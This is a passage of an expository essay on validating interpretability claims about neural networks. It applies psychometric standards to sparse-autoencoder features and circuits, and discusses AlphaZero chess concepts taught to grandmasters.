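| Ancestry components, from DNA | Ancestral populations | Good estimates for some recent mixtures | Different histories give the same components | A correction for ancestry, and proportions where the history fits |
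| SAE features, from a network's activations | Variables the network computes with | Steering with some features has the effect their labels predict | Many features change with the seed, and partly random SAEs score nearly as well | A tool for exploring networks, and some features with causal effects |

Eight standards recur in these cases. Most of them apply to networks, some more easily than to people.

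### Reappearance and null models

The replication standard carries over fully to neural networks. Psychologists repeat a study with new people, while interpretability researchers can vary the texts, the SAE's random seed or the training of the network itself. Retraining the SAE tests the extraction method, but only retraining the network shows whether another network would learn the same variable. The features that a claim depends on should reappear in a new SAE dictionary, with similar directions and similar activations on unseen text. If only the subspace they span reappears, the claim should be about that subspace.

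Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the inside of networks, recommends finding out which source of variation matters most. If a score has reliability r, using n times as many prompts raises it to

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 50 prompts give a reliability of 0.6, 100 prompts should give 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. But if most of the variation comes from the seed, more prompts won't help.

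Null models also transfer fully, and they suit networks better than people, because researchers can give a copy of a network random weights but can't produce a person with a normal brain who has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues list other options that take little compute, such as resetting one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy. If the real network scores better than all of twenty such nulls, the p-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05.

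Mechanistic Validity uses invented numbers to show how to report the result. A method scores 0.48 on a trained network, 0.38 with random directions and 0.33 on the untrained network. The findings are the differences, 0.10 and 0.15, and both must be larger than the variation between reruns to pass. Even then, an untrained network is a weak null for many claims because it lacks everything that training produces. A higher score on the trained network shows that it has learned something, which may not be what the label describes.

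### Rival models, categories and continua

Psychologists comparing theories of g have had to rely mostly on correlations that several theories predict equally well. Researchers studying a neural network can look for an experiment where two explanations predict different results. An explanation passes if the experiment was chosen in advance and the rival's prediction turns out to be wrong. This standard carries over fully to neural networks, though there can be more rival explanations than anyone can test.

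Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. Sometimes many descriptions fit the same observations, and researchers can respond by allowing only simpler descriptions. In other cases the network actually has several routes to the same answer, each sufficient alone, and researchers need more precise interventions to separate them. Simplicity may not be enough to choose a description, because many incompatible circuits (sets of connected components that together perform a task) can remain even after researchers keep only the smallest ones that reproduce the network's behaviour.

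Some claims also take much more work to establish than others. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example proves that some circuit of at most three components is enough for a task. To prove that no smaller circuit is enough, a researcher has to rule out every circuit of one or two components, and a network with 100 components has 5,050 of these. The number of trials needed to rule out a circuit also grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold for success, so a circuit that misses the threshold by 0.02 takes about 25 times as many trials as one that misses it by 0.10.

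Tests that distinguish categories from continua only partly carry over to neural networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets most activations to exactly zero, so every feature looks like a category with members and non-members. A fair test has to use the network's own activations along the feature's direction. It also has to compare them with data simulated from a continuum, as newer taxometric studies do. MAXCOV, one of the taxometric tests, works best when the indicators are nearly unrelated within each group, which is unlikely when they are all computed from the same text.

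To test whether a variable works as a category or a continuum, researchers can set it to a series of intermediate values and watch the output. If the effect appears suddenly at one value, later layers may be using the variable as a category, although the final choice of a word can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one. If the effect grows steadily, the variable is probably a continuum. The feature could be real in either case. The network may also use a shape that taxometrics doesn't test for, such as the circle for days of the week.

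### Agreement, prediction and invariance

The standards for convergent and discriminant evidence carry over fully. Mechanistic Validity adapts the multitrait-multimethod matrix to circuits. Results from two methods for the same circuit should agree more than results from one method for two different circuits. A "legal language" feature would pass if it agreed closely with a classifier trained on legal texts and much less with a classifier for formal language in general.

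Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features fills in only one comparison in this matrix, between SAEs with different seeds. This is closer to evidence of reliability, because both SAEs use the same method. Mueller and colleagues add further evidence by comparing features with classifiers for tense, voice and other known concepts. But SAEs and classifiers use the same activations and may share errors, so it also helps to check how editing a feature affects the network's behavior.

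Whether a feature improves predictions beyond simple baselines carries over fully as a test of usefulness. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest this is probably because the features summarize the activations and so add no information. The diabetes subtypes have the same limitation. To pass the test, a feature would have to improve on the baseline's predictions for new texts when both methods learn from the same examples. A feature that fails may still be real, as with steering.

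Invariance partly carries over. Within one network, a researcher can add the same amount of a feature while the network processes English prose, French prose and computer code, and check whether the effect is the same. Which settings to compare depends on the claim. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a feature for a grammatical contrast should stay the same when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not.

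Comparing different networks is harder because each dictionary has its own features, whereas people can be given the same questionnaire. Researchers have to match the features first, which biases the comparison towards agreement, as rotating the Tsimane factors towards the American ones did. Mechanistic Validity suggests comparing each network's score with that of its own untrained version. This corrects for differences in starting point, which correspond to the constants τ in a questionnaire, but not for differences in units, which correspond to the loadings λ.

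The standard that a label should be no broader than its evidence applies fully to neural networks, where researchers can write as many test texts as the label requires. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a feature labelled "deception", which researchers should also test on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions. They should include passages that activate the feature moderately, since most labels are based on the passages that activate it most strongly. A label passes if it correctly predicts activation on close alternatives as well as on random text. If the feature responds to lying villains in novels but not to a fraudster's emails, a better label is "dishonest characters in fiction".

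### A proportionality test for a group of features

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's proportionality test, which the life-satisfaction scale failed, could also help validate features. The version described here is a new, untested proposal.

Suppose an SAE has three features labelled "legal language", and a researcher suspects that all three reflect a single variable in the network. The test has four steps:

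1. Record each feature's value on many texts, before the SAE sets small values to zero.
2. Fit a one-factor model to these values to get a loading λ<sub>i</sub> for each feature.
3. Change the texts in several ways that might separate different kinds of legal language.
4. Divide each feature's average change by its loading.

If change k affects the features only through one variable f, then

Δ<sub>ik</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>Δf<sub>k</sub>

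where Δ<sub>ik</sub> is the average change in feature i and Δf<sub>k</sub> is the change in the variable. Step 4 should then give the same number for every feature. Here are invented results.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Change after rewriting in plain English | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Change after adding archaic terms | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
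| Change after adding case citations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The plain-English version gives −0.5 and the archaic terms give 0.2 for all three features. The citations give 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5. A single variable can't account for this, so feature 3 must also respond to citations in some other way. The label "legal language" hid the difference, and a factor analysis of texts with few citations would hide it too.

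Using the values before the cut-off matters because, when features describe the same text, one can absorb part of another. Their final activations can then break the proportions even if the network has only one variable. Instead of editing the text, the researcher can edit a layer earlier than the one the SAE was trained on. Editing the SAE's own layer would not test the network, because adding a direction there changes the three values by amounts that depend only on the SAE's weights.

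A group of features would pass if the ratio were the same for every feature, within sampling error, across many different changes. Randomly chosen groups should fail the same test. Passing wouldn't show that the label is right, and two variables would also pass if every change moved them in the same proportion. But interpretability researchers can choose changes that are likely to separate two variables, whereas psychologists are usually limited to the outcomes their surveys include.

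### Proposed frameworks

Several groups have proposed general rules for claims about networks, but they disagree about what such rules should do. Mechanistic Validity sorts evidence into five types of validity (construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive) and rates a claim by its weakest type. In its case study, most SAE features get the lowest grade, "proposed", and the best get a grade close to "causally suggestive".

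This rule prevents one impressive score from hiding a lack of other evidence, but it can be too strict. For example, one criterion is whether a finding holds in other kinds of network. A feature could be a real variable in one model and absent from every other, and that absence shouldn't weaken a claim about that model alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues avoid the problem by setting separate standards for each kind of claim. Strong evidence that a feature helps to steer a model includes better results than simple baselines and a check for side effects. Strong evidence for a claim about mechanism includes ruling out other routes through the network.

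Hu and colleagues propose a series of questions instead of a fixed checklist. Researchers return to these questions as they learn more: which object to study, whether the network uses its information, what role it has, how it works with other parts, and what stays the same across conditions. The answer to the last question can change which object they study. For example, if individual features vary between seeds but their subspace doesn't, researchers should start again with the subspace. On a checklist, the same result might appear only as a failed stability test.

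Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that "validation is not identification." For instance, steering can validate a feature by showing that it affects the output, but this doesn't show that the SAE's directions are the network's own. Lin and Liu want researchers to state in their papers whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

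One study examined ten papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random. None had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim. A larger audit found no such section in 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so the result is weak evidence about the full texts.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a stricter standard than disclosure, called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene with proper controls, and then check the claim in a new setting without adjusting anything. Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and 13 of 15 hypotheses failed to meet the thresholds set in advance. Bugaud then tested a surviving prediction on 300 new networks.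 Of the networks predicted to have the property, 97.8 per cent had it. This is an unusually demanding test, but researchers can't train 300 new copies of a large language model for each claim.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is one correct explanation to find. Méloux and colleagues think the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. But once researchers have decided which questions an explanation should answer, they can measure which explanation answers them best. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of those. Realists, who think there is one correct explanation, can accept this too, because evidence that fits several mechanisms can't show which one the network uses.

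In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers broad abilities of language models, such as reasoning. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's networks of predictions to Borsboom's causal account because nobody has reliably linked such abilities to structures inside a model. This objection to the causal account is weaker for features, which are already inside the model and which researchers can change directly.

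All of these frameworks still require judgment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes another five-part evaluation but notes that its thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that checks a claimed circuit against a list of guidelines. In a toy example, the circuit met most of the guidelines, but the researchers who found it hadn't tried other starting points or explored the alternatives when components tied for removal, so it may be one of several equally good circuits.

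### The argument from usefulness

Some researchers think that SAE features need only be useful. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are poorly suited to acting on known concepts but good for discovering unknown ones. They think this explains why SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting or steering towards a chosen concept, yet do well when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

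An unreliable feature does little harm here, because researchers can test the hypothesis on new headlines without using the SAE. The headlines must be new, just as testing the depression biotypes required held-out patients.

This argument is convincing for using SAEs to study headlines, medical notes or speeches, but less convincing for conclusions about the network itself. Peng and colleagues also describe a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme, but the researchers needed interventions to confirm it.

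Even when a method is useful for finding concepts, its failure to find one doesn't show that the concept is absent. An auditor who finds a feature for racial bias has a lead to investigate, but failing to find one doesn't establish that the model is unbiased. Méloux and colleagues agree that exploratory work doesn't need their full procedure, but add that even a test of usefulness can give impressive results for a random network if it doesn't include a null model.

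### Chess concepts with no human name

The standards are hardest to apply when nobody has a word for the concept. AlphaZero is a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that the program's activations contain many concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack.

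They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. From each position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the one it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z<sub>t</sub>⁺ ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub>⁻

at every step t. Here z<sub>t</sub>⁺ is the network's activations in the preferred continuation and z<sub>t</sub>⁻ its activations in a worse one. The vector is a candidate for a concept that explains the plan.

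Such vectors are easy to find. One of the layers has 16,384 dimensions, and if there are fewer inequalities than dimensions, some vector almost always satisfies all of them, even in a network with random weights. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from two later filters.

The first filter tested whether the concept was teachable. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version. It studied examples of the concept and was then tested on new ones. Schut and colleagues compared it with a student that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student given the concept examples learned faster. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

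The second filter tested for novelty by checking whether the vector was easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from those on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original set.

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve puzzles based on those concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, and the correct answer was always AlphaZero's move.

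| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence that the grandmasters improved.

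It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. The experiment with an AI student controlled for this kind of general improvement, but the paper describes no such control for the grandmasters. A better design would teach some of them with examples of one concept and test them on another. A gain would be evidence that they had learned a concept only if it was larger when the lesson and the test covered the same one.

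The concepts meet only some of the other standards. They worked on new positions, but each was taught to only one grandmaster, and all came from one network. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, might not learn them. An independent chess engine could check whether the grandmasters had found better moves or had just learned to imitate AlphaZero. The novelty filter may also let through ideas that players already know but that rarely appear in their games. The grandmasters had solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching.

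Intervening directly on the new concepts would help to show whether AlphaZero uses them. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) amplified concepts inside the network, but only ones that people had already named.

We also do not know whether the concepts apply beyond standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. Another chess network plays at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the back-row pieces. If AlphaZero's concepts are general ideas about chess, they should also help in that variant.

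When a concept has no label, its examples must serve as its definition. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. The intrusion test for topics could be adapted for such concepts. A grandmaster would see several positions from one concept and one from another, and try to pick out the intruder. A grandmaster who did this reliably would have grasped the category without a name for it.

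If someone later proposes a name for a concept, researchers can test the name too. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score an explanation of a chess move by how well the idea it describes applies to new positions. Language models did poorly when asked for explanations directly, often pointing out superficial facts about the board. Their average score nearly tripled when Press and Golubev had them look for properties that appeared after one move but not after another. A name for one of AlphaZero's concepts could fail this test even if grandmasters can learn the concept from examples.
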